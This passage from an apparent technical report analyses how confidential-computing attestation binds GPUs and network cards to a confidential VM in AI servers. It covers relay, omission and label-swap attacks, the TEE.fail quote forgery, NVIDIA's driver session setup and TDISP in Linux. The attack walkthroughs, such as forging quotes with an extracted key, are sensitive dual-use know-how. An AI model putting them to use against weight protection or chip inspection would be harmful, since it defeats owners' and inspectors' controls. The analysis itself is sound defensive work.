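| Stale evidence mixed with fresh | A network card's token predates a change to its firmware | Yes, if the card's own signature covers the nonce |
| One device counted twice | GPU 1 signs two reports, one of them presented as GPU 2's | No |
| Wrong label | The two network cards' tokens have each other's labels | No |

A nonce makes substitution harder because it stops the operator from copying a good GPU's token once and reusing it indefinitely. The operator instead needs a good GPU that is switched on and reachable whenever a challenge arrives. This is a modest obstacle, since a single good GPU could answer for many servers unless the verifiers compare device identities.

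An operator has an incentive to omit a token that would fail its check. If GPU 8 has outdated firmware, its token will fail, but the other eleven will pass without it. *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a car in which each tyre is a separate component, and which is still unsafe with three good wheels. The verifier has to know how many parts to expect, but the evidence may not include that number. According to the IETF's *Intel profile* (2025), a draft on attestation for Intel platforms, composite evidence may not fully describe what a platform contains.

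A trusted list of parts exposes the missing GPU 8, but not an extra GPU that the operator installed later and left off the list. The unlisted GPU matters more to an inspector measuring the server's computing power than to a weight owner, whose VM can send weights only to GPUs on the list.

A shared nonce does prevent stale evidence from being mixed with fresh evidence, since a saved token contains an old nonce. Sun and colleagues require the verifier to check the nonce in each device's evidence separately, because a fresh nonce in an outer token does not show when a card signed the evidence inside.

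The verifier can often catch double counting without any new mechanism. Each NVIDIA GPU has its own permanent identity key, so if eight reports contain only seven distinct identities, one GPU has been counted twice. The verifier has to compare identities rather than whole reports, because two reports from one GPU may differ in some of their bytes. Double counting is harder to catch across two servers, because the operator can present the same GPU in both servers' bundles without either bundle containing a duplicate. To catch this, the verifier has to keep a record of identities across servers, which an inspector counting chips would need anyway.

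A wrong label can change the verdict. Suppose one network card carries only encrypted traffic and the other can read unencrypted data directly from GPU memory. A sensible policy would set much stricter requirements for the second card's firmware. If the collector swaps the labels, the verifier applies the lenient rule to the second card, even though both cards are genuine, are in the chassis and signed the right nonce. Sun and colleagues state that the verifier can detect the swap only if it has a trusted record of which identity belongs in which position.

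### The TEE.fail experiment

*TEE.fail*, a poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes an attack on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software containers in Intel TDX virtual machines. The researchers presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications built on dstack, one that hosts Jupyter programming notebooks and one that provides a front end to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while the workloads ran without any hardware protection.

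Two separate weaknesses made this possible. First, the researchers had used physical access to obtain an Intel-certified key from a server whose attestation status was still fully trusted and up to date. With that key they could sign TDX quotes for software running outside a confidential VM. Second, nothing in the GPU's report tied it to a particular VM, so a report from elsewhere worked as well as a local one.

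The key the researchers extracted was Intel's, and they borrowed the GPU evidence from another computer. The Hacker News (2025) quoted them as writing that the extracted keys "can be used to compromise Nvidia's GPU Confidential Computing", which a reader could misread as saying that they had broken the GPU's own keys.

Without the Intel key, the attackers could still have put another computer's GPU report in the bundle, but they would have needed a genuine confidential VM to produce the quote. The CPU would have protected the applications' memory, and measured software in the VM could have checked which GPU it was using. Chuang and colleagues used forged quotes in this part of their work, so their result does not show that a relayed GPU report alone defeats an intact VM whose software checks its GPU.

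Now suppose that the attackers had the Intel key but that the scheme tied the GPU to the VM. If the tie were a hash of the GPU's report in the VM's quote, the attackers could sign a quote containing any hash they liked. To withstand this attack, the tie would have to appear in evidence from the GPU, which the attackers couldn't forge with the Intel key. A scheme can therefore bind the components well and still fail to defend against compromised CPU keys.

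### Where a loose bundle is enough

A loose bundle saves a good deal of work for a customer who wants to know that both the CPU and the GPU are genuine and properly configured. The protected environments on an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU are independent, and customers originally had to use two attestation services to check them. Intel (2026) addresses this inconvenience with a single Trust Authority workflow that covers a confidential VM and one or more NVIDIA H100 or B200 GPUs.

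Independence also makes a system easier to maintain. Each manufacturer can change its evidence format, publish new expected values or revoke a certificate without consulting the others. If NVIDIA revokes the certificate of GPU 5, only the token for GPU 5 fails, so the operator knows which part to replace. A combined verdict of "fail" would not identify the part. With a loose bundle, a technician can also swap a broken GPU for another approved one without the new signed inventory that a scheme listing device identities would need.

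The case for relying on a bundle of valid tokens is strongest when the verifier already trusts the server's operator. Rezabek and colleagues (2026) point out that in conventional cloud deployments, the hardware owner, host manager and VM operator are often one company or are bound by enforceable contracts. *Proof of Cloud* accordingly treats relay, in which a token is fetched from another machine, as irrelevant where the cloud provider runs a trusted host, and as a central threat where the host is untrusted. An honest operator has no reason to relay tokens, so the remaining risk is mistakes, such as old firmware or a GPU with the wrong settings, which individual tokens are good at exposing.

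A loose bundle is sufficient only if the verifier trusts the software that gathers the evidence as well as the operator's intentions. In Parno's original attack, the owner of the PC is honest and malware does the forwarding. Similarly, a company might trust its own staff and still have an intruder on its host, who would then control that software.

That condition excludes most people who want attestation for AI servers, because they want protection from the operator or from whoever controls its host. A draft at the IETF for Azure machines with Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs states that the relying party must verify that the CPU, the guest VM and the accelerators are cryptographically bound before it releases anything to them.

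### What a signature over the bundle adds

An obvious improvement is to have one component sign the whole collection. If *E*₁ to *E*₁₂ are the tokens from the example server, H is a hash function and *sk*_L is the lead attester's private key, the outer signature could be

σ = Sign(*sk*_L, *n* ‖ H(*E*₁) ‖ … ‖ H(*E*₁₂))

Nobody can remove or replace a token after the lead attester signs, and the nonce shows that the signature is new. But the collector gathers the tokens before that. In the two-building example, it can fetch the remote GPU's report, pass it to the lead attester with the others, and get a valid signature over the entire false collection.

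Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the collector in their design chooses which labels and hashes to submit to the lead attester. The outer signature therefore proves that the set is intact and fresh, but not that it is complete or that the labels are right. They leave physical location and relay outside the scope of the draft.

Richardson and colleagues use the phrase "signing fool" for an attesting component that signs another's evidence without verifying its signature. Verifying the signature first keeps out forged tokens, but a relayed token still passes because its signature is valid. To add evidence about a device's location, the signer needs information that the tokens lack. That information might come from an encrypted session with the holder of the GPU's certified key, a protected hardware path to a particular slot, or a trusted list of the devices that belong in the server.

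*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network in which software in each VM collects NVIDIA's attestation output and machine details, then embeds them in the user data field of the TDX quote. The field has only 64 bytes, so the software presumably puts a hash there. The paper calls the result "unified attestation" and describes it as a single cryptographic proof.

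The quote then proves only that software in the VM submitted this particular GPU evidence. Whether the evidence also shows that the GPU is attached to the VM depends on how the software got it. If the software authenticated the GPU and then used the same protected connection for its data, the nested token is strong evidence that the GPU is attached. If the software accepted a file from the host, the token shows only which GPU evidence the host chose to supply.

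### Classes of composite attester and ways to bind them

Richardson and colleagues set out the possible arrangements in classes, according to where each component's evidence goes and who appraises it.

| Class | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 0 | The lead attester measures every component directly, and the components have no signing keys |
| 1 | Each component signs its own evidence, and the lead attester passes it on without appraising it |
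| 2 | The lead attester runs a verifier inside the machine and includes that verifier's results in its own evidence |
| 3B | The lead attester passes on all the evidence, and the remote verifier consults other verifiers about the components |
| 3P | The lead attester sends component evidence to outside verifiers and includes their results in its own evidence |
| 4 | Two attesting environments, such as a CPU and a TPM, cover the same target |
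| 5 | Different components use different arrangements |

The example server could fall into several of these classes. It is Class 1 if the VM forwards the GPUs' reports unchanged, and Class 3P if the VM sends them to NVIDIA's service and forwards the results. In either case, a verifier that accepts a loose bundle has checked only the individual components' evidence. Somebody must also check the arrangement of the components and the relationships between them. The draft calls the verifier that does the first check a "verifier le petit" and the one that does the second a "verifier le grand".

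The taxonomy is not a standard, and its account of binding changed during 2026. In a February working copy, Richardson and colleagues listed three ways to bind a collection: nonce broadcast, projection and the lead attester's signature. In the March version, they dropped nonce broadcast as a separate method and noted that the lead attester's signature can cover a broadcast nonce. At the end of August, they replaced the draft with a short notice that the work had moved to an IETF wiki.

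Nonce broadcast means sending one nonce to every component. If each signature covers the nonce, this proves that every component signed after the verifier issued the nonce. It doesn't prove that the components are in the same machine, as the example of the GPU in building B shows, so it seems right that the March version no longer treats nonce broadcast as a way of binding on its own.

A projection is a sorted set of pairs, each with a source and a destination. The draft gives no more detail, but the pairs could describe which components connect to each other, so the set for the example server might contain (VM, GPU 1), (VM, GPU 2) and so on. A verifier could use it to find a missing GPU, a GPU listed twice or a card in the wrong position. These checks are only as reliable as the source of the pairs. If the host supplies them, the verifier is again following Parno's faulty rule and letting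 the computer report which chips it contains.

The lead attester's signature shows who vouches for the collection and protects it from later changes. It could cover a nonce, all the component evidence and a projection. How well it proves that the components belong to one machine then depends on how the lead attester learned which devices it was connected to. The February copy also mentions cryptographically linking the components' evidence, which could reduce this dependence. If a GPU signs a value that only one VM could have supplied, and the VM signs that GPU's identity, the verifier can compare the two statements itself. The GPU's signature still has to arrive over the connection that carries the VM's data. Otherwise, the host could relay the value to building B as easily as it relayed the nonce.

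## Binding the GPU through the confidential virtual machine

In most deployed systems, software inside the confidential VM has to make this connection. It checks the GPU's evidence and sends data to the GPU only through an encrypted session. The remote verifier deals with the GPU only through this software, which it identifies from the CPU's quote and relies on to handle the GPU properly.

NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a CPU that supports confidential VMs. Alibaba Cloud describes rental machines that combine TDX protection for the VM, an SPDM session between the driver and the GPU, and remote attestation of the GPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential workloads on Kubernetes (software that manages containers across many servers), calls the CPU "the attestation trust anchor".

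The chain of trust from the CPU to the GPU has four links:

1. The CPU's quote identifies the software in the VM, including the GPU driver.
2. The driver and a GPU agree on a secret and derive session keys from it.
3. Software in the VM verifies the GPU's certificates and report, and confirms that they belong to the GPU at the other end of the session.
4. The software refuses to use the GPU if any check fails.

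### From the quote to the driver

The GPU's report does not cover the driver. A developer who had compiled and loaded a modified kernel driver for another purpose was surprised when GPU verification still passed, according to the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

Besides the driver, the CPU's measurements have to cover the program that checks the GPU, its policy and its copies of the trusted root certificates. If the policy is in a file on an unprotected disk, the host can edit it, and an unmodified checking program will then apply the host's policy.

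### How the driver and the GPU agree on keys

The session begins when NVIDIA's driver loads. A 2024 copy of the driver's source code shows most of the procedure. The driver acts as the SPDM requester, and one of the GPU's internal processors responds.

1. The two sides agree on a protocol version and algorithms. The driver supports only one configuration: 384-bit elliptic-curve signatures and key exchange, SHA-384 for hashing and AES-256-GCM for encryption.
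2. The driver fetches the GPU's certificates.
3. The driver picks a random number *a* and sends *aG*, where *G* is a fixed public point on the elliptic curve. The GPU picks *b* and sends *bG*. Both sides can now compute *abG*, but the host, which sees only *aG* and *bG*, cannot feasibly do so.
4. The GPU signs the exchange, including both public values, with the private key that matches one of its certificates.
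5. Both sides derive a master secret from *abG*. The driver can export the secret only once, and the code then erases it from the session's memory.

The signature in step 4 prevents the host from running one key exchange with the driver and another with the GPU, then decrypting and re-encrypting everything that passes between them.

The driver derives 44 keys from the master secret. Gu and colleagues listed them by following the driver's calls on an H100.

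| Part of the GPU | Traffic that the keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| System processor | Commands, small memory transfers and fault reports | 6 |
| SEC2 security processor | Protected data and commands from user programs and the kernel, and commands to wipe memory | 6 |
| Eight copy engines | Bulk data, with separate keys for each direction and for user programs and the kernel | 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 |

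CENSUS reached the same total on Google Cloud, where the driver's key store had 112 slots and used 44 of them.

Although newer PCIe hardware can give a device access to a VM's private memory, the GPU on these systems cannot read it. The driver instead encrypts the data with AES-GCM and places it in a shared buffer, and the GPU copies it out and decrypts it. The host can read the buffer but finds only encrypted data. AES-GCM also attaches a tag to each message, which the receiver uses to detect any change. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), both sides count the messages, so an old message that the host resends fails to decrypt.

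Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the system processor but leaves most of the queue information around them readable. The host might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands by changing the pointers in that queue.

The GPU that matters for protecting model weights is whichever device holds the other copy of the session keys, because that device can decrypt the weights. The keys also prevent the host from moving a GPU to another VM with the weights still in its memory. According to NVIDIA's guide to operating secure AI systems, the keys disappear when the driver shuts down, and the GPU will not start another session until a reset has wiped it.

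### Attestation after the session starts

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the GPU as releasing its session keys only after attestation succeeds. This would be a strong safeguard, but the 2024 driver code sets up the session as the driver starts, before attestation. Its function for checking the GPU's certificate chain does nothing except return "true". According to a comment in the code, the verifier is responsible for checking the chain.

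According to a reply on NVIDIA's forum, in *Why SPDM session must be established before GSP-RM boots*, the driver uses this order because the CPU encrypts every later boot command to the GPU. The keys therefore have to exist before the GPU's main firmware can start. Attestation comes after the GPU has booted. NVIDIA may have changed the order for Blackwell, so a designer would need to check the driver version in use.

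Attestation controls the "ready" state, without which the GPU will not run workloads. Gu and colleagues say the user can choose to switch the GPU to this state once the checks have succeeded, and their slides show the single command that does so. The GPU apparently does not confirm that anybody ran the checks, so a carelessly written or malicious program in the VM could skip attestation and issue the command.

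### Whether one identity signs both the session and the report

Starting the session early is safe only if the later check applies to the same device. Suppose the host shows the driver a software imitation of a GPU. The driver accepts any certificate chain, so the imitation can complete the key exchange with a key pair and certificate it generated itself. When software in the VM requests an attestation report, the imitation forwards the request to a genuine GPU in building B. If the software checks the report against the genuine GPU's certificates but never compares them with the certificate from the session, it will approve the genuine GPU and send the weights to the imitation.

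This attack fails if the same key has to sign both the key exchange and the report, because the imitation doesn't have the genuine GPU's private key. The public evidence suggests that one key does sign both:

- The driver sets up the session with the certificate in the GPU's default slot, and its session record has a field called `pAttestationCertChain`, which suggests that the driver keeps the session's certificates for attestation.
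- The developer in the forum thread about driver measurements traced the report to a request for signed measurements made through the same SPDM library.

However, the session code does not determine which certificate slot the report request uses. The driver also asks the GPU to leave firmware measurements out of the key exchange, so the signature on the exchange provides evidence about the firmware only through the certificate. Nertney describes the session as having two parts, a key exchange and the retrieval of the report, but does not say that one key signs both. Edgeless Systems, a confidential-computing company, says that the GPU signs its firmware measurement together with the key-exchange values and that the VM derives the session key only after verification. That signature would settle the question, but this account conflicts with the driver code.

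The GPU's attestation key most likely signs both, though none of these sources proves it. A designer can avoid relying on this by making the guest software (the software in the VM) compare the two certificate chains and stop if they identify different GPUs. Even if the GPU uses different keys for the two jobs, both chains should lead to the same device identity certificate, which is unique to one chip. The driver's kernel code is open source, so a designer can add the comparison and a reviewer can look for it.

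### A constructed example of the REPORTDATA calculation

The remote verifier also needs evidence of which GPU report the guest software accepted. The calculation below is a constructed example of how to provide it, and does not describe a particular product. It uses three inputs:

- *N*, the verifier's 32-byte nonce;
- *E*, the GPU evidence, meaning the attestation report with its certificates;
- *PK*, a public key that the VM has just generated, whose private key never leaves the VM.

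Software in the VM computes

REPORTDATA = SHA-512(*N* ‖ SHA-256(*E*) ‖ SHA-256(*PK*))

SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, so the input is three 32-byte pieces, or 96 bytes in total. SHA-512 reduces this to 64 bytes, which exactly fills the field in the quote. Because the pieces have fixed lengths, nobody can shift the boundaries between them to give the same 96 bytes a different meaning.

The VM then sends the quote, *E* and *PK* to the verifier, which already has *N*. The verifier repeats the calculation, compares the result with REPORTDATA and checks the CPU and GPU evidence in the usual way. If every check passes, the verifier can encrypt the weights' decryption key with *PK*, so that only the VM can recover it.

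So far the VM has chosen the GPU's nonce itself, and the verifier can't tell whether the GPU signed its report a second ago or last week. The VM can fix this by deriving the GPU's nonce from its own key and the verifier's nonce:

*n*_GPU = SHA-256(*N* ‖ SHA-256(*PK*))

This converts 64 bytes to 32, the size of an SPDM nonce. The VM has to compute *n*_GPU before REPORTDATA, because *E* will contain *n*_GPU. The GPU's evidence then depends on the VM's key, and the CPU's quote depends on the GPU's evidence.

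| Step | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Including *N* in REPORTDATA | The operator reuses an old quote |
| Including the hash of *E* | The collector swaps the GPU evidence after the VM has requested the quote |
| Including the hash of *PK* | Someone between the VM and the verifier substitutes another key and receives the secrets |
| Deriving *n*_GPU from *N* and *PK* | The operator reuses a GPU report from an earlier challenge or from another VM |

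A live relay can still pass all these checks. The VM's request for a report travels through the host, which can forward *n*_GPU to building B. The GPU there will sign any 32 bytes it receives, so it returns a valid report containing the right nonce. The VM hashes that report into REPORTDATA, and the verifier's calculation matches. The match shows only that software in the VM accepted this report for this challenge, so the GPU that signed the report may not be the one receiving the data.

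Comparing the session's certificate with the report's certificate closes that gap, because the host cannot complete the key exchange as the GPU in building B. The host could in principle forward the entire session, including the key exchange, to building B, but then the GPU there would hold the keys and the host would only relay encrypted data between two protected chips. This would not harm a weight owner, since the weights would still reach only an attested GPU. But an inspector trying to establish which chips are in building A would still get the wrong answer.

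### The CENSUS test on Google Cloud

CENSUS built a working version of this kind of binding in April 2025, using an Intel TDX virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100. It had to connect the two attestation procedures by hand because Intel's combined service did not yet work on Google Cloud. A server program in the VM communicated with a client outside it.

1. The client sends a nonce.
2. The server generates a key pair and a self-signed certificate containing the nonce. It obtains a TDX quote with the nonce and a hash of the certificate in REPORTDATA, and returns both the quote and the certificate.
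3. The client checks the quote's signature, measurements and nonce, and confirms that the certificate matches the hash.
4. The client opens a TLS connection and makes sure that the server presents the same certificate.
5. The server chooses a new nonce for the GPU. It checks that the GPU is in confidential mode, is not in developer mode and is ready, then carries out GPU attestation.
6. The server returns NVIDIA's signed result over the TLS connection. The client checks the result against a policy and uploads its workload through the same server.

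The client can use the hash in REPORTDATA to verify that its TLS connection ends at a program holding a key supplied by software in the attested VM. If the measurements cover the server program, nobody on the network or the host can replace the GPU result on its way to the client. The check for developer mode is sensible because, as Nertney explains, this mode keeps the encryption but re-enables the GPU's performance counters, which can reveal information about the workload.

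The first of the design's two weaknesses is that the server chooses the GPU's nonce, so the client has to rely on the server for evidence that the GPU's report is fresh. In Nertney's 2023 description, each instance of NVIDIA's attestation service stores a nonce and device for 24 hours and rejects a repeat. That blocks some replays, but it doesn't connect the nonce to this client's request. Deriving the GPU's nonce from the client's nonce and the server's certificate would take one extra hash and let the client check freshness itself.

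The other weakness is that the VM obtains its quote before the GPU produces any evidence, so the quote can't contain a hash of that evidence, and only the TLS connection ties them together. This is enough for the client at the time, but if the client later gives the quote and the GPU result to an auditor, the auditor can't confirm that they came through the same connection. The constructed calculation avoids this because the link is in the signed quote.

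### Designs published in 2026

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this chain to prove facts about AI models, such as that a developer fine-tuned a model on a particular dataset. Software in a TDX virtual machine performs the operation with an H100 and measures the inputs and outputs. It then puts the measurements, the GPU's attestation token, the name of the operation and the challenge in REPORTDATA, presumably as a hash, since the field has only 64 bytes. Producing the CPU quote and the GPU token took between 0.8 and 1.1 seconds in the paper's dataset tests, which is negligible for a job that runs for minutes or hours.

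Chantasantitam and colleagues state that the SPDM session "cryptographically binds all subsequent run-time interactions to the attested GPU instance". That is correct if the session and the token belong to the same GPU, which depends on the driver and the software that checks the certificates. They verified their protocol with Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols. The proof covers the protocol's exchange of evidence under its stated assumptions, but not how NVIDIA's driver handles certificates. Their attack model also excludes an attacker who physically swaps the GPU.

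*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness in the VM itself. A Kubernetes administrator can often open a command line inside a running confidential VM as its most privileged user. The quote still shows the expected boot software, because the measurements are taken before the administrator gets in. The administrator could then probably read the workload's data before it reaches the GPU or take the session keys from the driver.

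The design adds a kernel module that the boot process measures. The module has the driver attest the GPUs, and the system sends the VM's and GPUs' reports to an outside service that runs in protected hardware. If all the reports pass, the service issues the module a signing key. The module then hashes the AI application and signs the hash, and the service releases the decryption keys only if the application matches the user's policy. The kernel also blocks memory dumps, so an administrator who gets into the VM cannot simply copy the application's memory.

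These extra steps had no measurable effect on performance in tests with an H200. However, the underlying protection, a confidential VM with the GPU in confidential mode, reduced throughput by 35 to 63 per cent compared with an unprotected system. The loss was smallest at the largest batch size.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes a network that puts GPU evidence in the quote's user data field. The network also keeps the VM's disk encrypted until an outside key service approves the attestation. Later attestation requests for the VM must come from the same network address. This rule would catch a VM that someone carelessly moved to another site, but would do little against an operator who controls the address and forwards traffic from it.

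Withholding a key in this way is safer than relying on the guest software to stop when a check fails, because a VM that skips the GPU check can't expose weights it has no key to decrypt. But the outside service can check only the reports it receives, so it still relies on the guest software to have obtained the GPU's report from the device at the other end of the session.

### What the guest software and the CPU must guarantee

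The verifier has to know that the measured guest software refuses an unverified GPU. A matching hash identifies the software without showing how it behaves. Somebody therefore has to read the source code, build it and confirm that the build produces the expected measurements. The reviewer should look for the following:

- The measurements cover the driver, the checking program and its policy.
- The software compares the identity in the GPU's report with the identity in the session.
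- The GPU enters the ready state, and the workload starts, only after every check has passed.
- The software repeats the checks whenever the driver opens a new session, since the host could have attached a different GPU in the meantime.
- Nobody can log in to the running VM and change any of this.

The scheme also depends completely on the CPU's keys. Gu and colleagues point out that compromising the VM effectively undermines the GPU's protection too, because the VM holds the sensitive data first and has full authority to configure the GPU. An attacker who can forge CPU quotes, as in the TEE.fail experiment, doesn't need to break into a genuine VM.

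Deriving the GPU's nonce from the VM's key does not prevent this. The attacker generates a key pair, computes *n*_GPU from the public key and the verifier's nonce, and has a genuine GPU anywhere in the world sign it. The attacker then computes the correct REPORTDATA and signs a quote containing it and the measurements of approved software. Every value matches, so the verifier encrypts the weights' key with *PK*, and the attacker decrypts it with the private key.

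The verifier could detect the forgery only if it had evidence from the GPU about the CPU or VM at the other end of the GPU's session. SPDM allows authentication in both directions, and NVIDIA's driver code contains an optional branch that presents a certificate to the GPU. The certificate would help only if its key belonged to one particular CPU or VM, the attacker had no copy of the key, and the GPU included that CPU or VM's identity in its signed report. If the driver's certificate were the same on every machine, the attacker's software could present it too.

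## Binding devices through the PCIe interface

In the GPU systems described so far, only the session keys shared by the driver and the GPU tie the GPU to a confidential VM. The host still controls how the GPU appears on the PCIe bus and can reconfigure it at any time. Newer CPUs and devices can create the tie in hardware through the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), defined in the PCI Express specification. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected environment such as a confidential VM. *PCI/TSM* (Williams, 2025), a set of patches containing Linux's shared code for TDISP, describes the protocol as extending a VM's trusted boundary to a device while the VM runs. The device can then read and write the VM's private memory directly.

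Under TDISP, a VM admits one interface at a time. That interface may be only one of several independent functions that a PCIe card provides so that several VMs can share the card. If the host in the example server assigned one function of a network card to the VM and kept another for itself, only the first would be inside the VM's boundary, even though the same chip and firmware would serve both.

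### The security managers at each end

The protocol runs between the TEE Security Manager (TSM) on the CPU side and the Device Security Manager (DSM) in the device. AMD's TSM is firmware on the AMD Secure Processor. Intel uses the TDX module, and Arm's confidential-computing design, CCA, uses similar protected software called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM).

The host itself could in principle encrypt the link to the device, but the VM would have no reason to trust keys that the host had chosen. Torvalds, in *Pull PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication from Dan Williams*, reproduces Williams's explanation that the only reason to give this job to the TSM is to let a confidential VM later ask the TSM to certify the device. Encryption by the host also faces a practical obstacle, because only one of the CPU architectures has a published way for an operating system to install keys in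 the root port, the CPU's end of the PCIe connection.

### From authentication to acceptance

The sequence has five steps.

1. **Authentication.** The host tells the TSM to connect to a device. The TSM gets the device's certificates through SPDM and agrees on session keys with the DSM. The host carries their messages through a mailbox in the device's PCIe configuration space.
2. **Link encryption.** The TSM uses the SPDM session to give the device keys for IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption), and installs matching keys in the root port. Hardware at both ends then encrypts the PCIe packets and detects any changes to them.
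3. **Locking.** The host assigns a function to the VM, and the VM asks the TSM to lock it. The device checks that its configuration is secure and moves from the UNLOCKED state to LOCKED.
4. **The interface report.** The VM reads a report from the device that lists its memory ranges, interrupt settings and other characteristics.
5. **Acceptance.** If the VM is satisfied with the device, it asks the TSM to move the interface to the RUN state. The device can now reach the VM's private memory.

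The VM needs the report in step 4 because the driver controls a device by reading and writing memory addresses, and the host decides what those addresses map to. A dishonest host could map them to ordinary memory that it can read. The report gives the first page and the number of pages in each of the device's ranges, so the VM can check that the host has mapped the right pages.

Each PCIe packet on an encrypted link also carries a bit called T that marks trusted traffic. According to *Add Device Security (TVM Guest) operations support*, a proposed Linux patch, the TSM and the DSM prevent a locked device from sending packets with T set to 1. The VM can therefore inspect the device before giving it access to anything. The patch leaves the decision to grant access to a relying party, which can base it on the device's measurements, the VM's own launch state and anything else it considers relevant.

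In Linux, the VM's administrator or a start-up program locks and accepts a device by writing to two control files, and the driver loads afterwards. NVIDIA's current drivers instead set up the encrypted session when they load, before attestation.

### What ends the binding

The binding lasts only while the locked settings stay the same. If software changes one of them, the device enters an ERROR state and stops sending trusted traffic. Torvalds notes that the settings include two bits in the device's command register. One allows the device to start memory transfers, and the other allows it to respond to reads and writes.

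Ordinary PCI code often writes to that register. *PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026), a set of patches for AMD systems, includes an experimental change that stops Linux from writing to it unnecessarily, presumably because a careless write would break the binding just as a malicious one would.

The VM can also unlock the interface deliberately, and the host can end the binding by disconnecting the TSM from the device. Before using the device again, the VM has to repeat the locking, report and acceptance steps. Linux does not yet handle this smoothly. A session at the 2025 Linux Plumbers Conference, *Confidential Devices (TEE I/O)*, listed error recovery as work to do after the basic support is complete.

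If the GPU maker revokes a device's certificate or finds a serious bug in its firmware, a device interface in the RUN state stays there until software in the VM detects the problem and unlocks the interface.

### Where the keys are and what the host can still do

| Key | Where it is | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Device's private signing key | The device | The device's identity and its signed measurements |
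| SPDM session keys | The TSM and the DSM | Messages that install link keys or change the interface's state |
| IDE link keys | The root port and the device | Packets on the PCIe link |
| Memory encryption keys | The CPU's memory hardware | The VM's private memory |

Neither the host nor the VM has any of these keys. According to the notes in *Intel TDX Trusted I/O (TDISP)*, the host and the TDX module cooperate to set up the link, but the module never exposes the IDE keys to the host.

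The host still carries most of the messages. According to the Linux kernel's source code, even the VM's requests to read the report or start the interface go through the host. AMD and Arm protect these requests in different ways. On AMD, the VM configures the device's memory access over a secure channel to the Secure Processor's firmware (Kardashevskiy, 2026, *coco/sev-guest*). On Arm, the host stores copies of the device's certificate, measurements and interface report. *coco/TSM* (Kumar K.V, 2026), a set of patches for Arm guests, makes the VM hash these copies and compare the results with digests from the RMM. The host can withhold a copy, but the VM will notice if the host has altered one.

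The host also chooses which device to offer. It can offer a genuine GPU with old firmware, or perhaps a device with a certificate that its owner made up. An encrypted link to such a device still works, so the VM has to check the certificates against roots it trusts and the measurements against approved values. Arm's digests don't replace these checks, since they show only that the VM has the same evidence as the RMM.

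The host can delay or drop messages, reset the device and see how much traffic passes and when. Torvalds also notes that the part of the CPU that connects to PCIe may support only a limited number of encrypted streams. The example server would need at least ten to protect all its GPUs and network cards, so its designer should check the limit before choosing the hardware.

### Comparison with encrypted staging

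Current GPU deployments often use encrypted staging, in which the driver and the GPU exchange encrypted data through a shared buffer.

| | Encrypted staging | TDISP |
|---|---|---|
| Who encrypts the data in transit | The driver and the GPU | The root port and the device, in hardware |
| Where the device reads data | A shared buffer | The VM's private memory |
| What the mechanism ties together | The driver's session and one GPU | One device function and one VM |
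| Effect of reconfiguring the device | The session keys do not detect it | The device enters the ERROR state |

Staging binds the data to the GPU that holds the session keys, but the host still controls the device's PCIe settings. TDISP also gives the VM control of those settings and the register mappings.

The two designs use memory in incompatible ways. Linux has a standard pool of shared memory for staging, called swiotlb. Drivers send an accepted device unencrypted data because the hardware encrypts the link, so the host could read any of that data placed in the pool. The fourth version of Kumar K.V's patches therefore bars accepted devices from using the pool. On AMD, Kardashevskiy's patches remove Linux's requirement that a confidential VM's devices use it. Avoiding the extra copy should also make transfers faster.

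TDISP removes some trust requirements but adds others. It relies on both the root port and the TSM to protect the data, whereas with staging the data is already encrypted when it reaches the root port, so a flaw there would expose very little. TDISP does prevent an intruder in the VM from copying the link keys from the driver, though this helps only a little if the intruder can read the same data in the VM's memory.

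IDE alone encrypts the link but does not bind the card to a particular VM. It protects all traffic on the link, including the host's own, from an interposer, a device inserted between the card and the slot to record traffic. But the host can still configure the card and assign it to any VM. A supplier that advertises "PCIe link encryption" may have completed only the first two of the five steps.

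### Linux support and the three implementations

Kardashevskiy lists the order in which Linux developers are adding the pieces:

1. link encryption, on the host only;
2. locking, the interface report and acceptance, on the host and in the VM;
3. direct access between the device and private memory;
4. device attestation, with certificates and measurements.

This plan leaves attestation until last, although it comes first in the protocol's logic. Williams explains that the work is divided into phases so that each is small enough to merge and useful by itself. As a result, a VM with only the first three phases could bind a device securely but would have no standard way to identify it. Slides from a December 2025 session at the Linux Plumbers Conference, *PCI Device Authentication and Encryption*, confirm that the shared code did not yet support device authentication. They propose borrowing this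 support from a separate Linux project that already had a way to present certificates and measurements to ordinary programs.

AMD is furthest ahead of the three manufacturers. Only its implementation, SEV-TIO, was in the code that Torvalds merged for Linux 6.19 in December 2025, and that code covered only link encryption. In February 2026, Kardashevskiy posted nine patches for the second phase, which let a VM lock, accept and unlock a device. AMD also publishes its unmerged code, so a cloud provider could use later phases before they reach the main version of Linux. AMD says Google's TPU 8tx system checks each TPU before giving it direct access to protected memory. This suggests a similar arrangement, but AMD's description doesn't show which protocol the system uses.

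Intel's version is TDX Connect. *PCI/TSM* (Xu, 2026), a series of 31 patches posted in March 2026, implements only its link encryption. Xu hoped to get the patches into Linux 7.1, a target he called "quite aggressive". Developers were still discussing one of them, *Introduce a "tdx_host" device*, in July, after the deadline for 7.1 had passed.

Intel has also changed which component manages SPDM. Its 2023 architecture specification describes a helper VM for this, the TEE-IO provisioning agent. In Xu's patches, the TDX module manages SPDM through an optional extension. A verifier needs to know which design a server uses, because the helper VM would be one more piece of software to trust.

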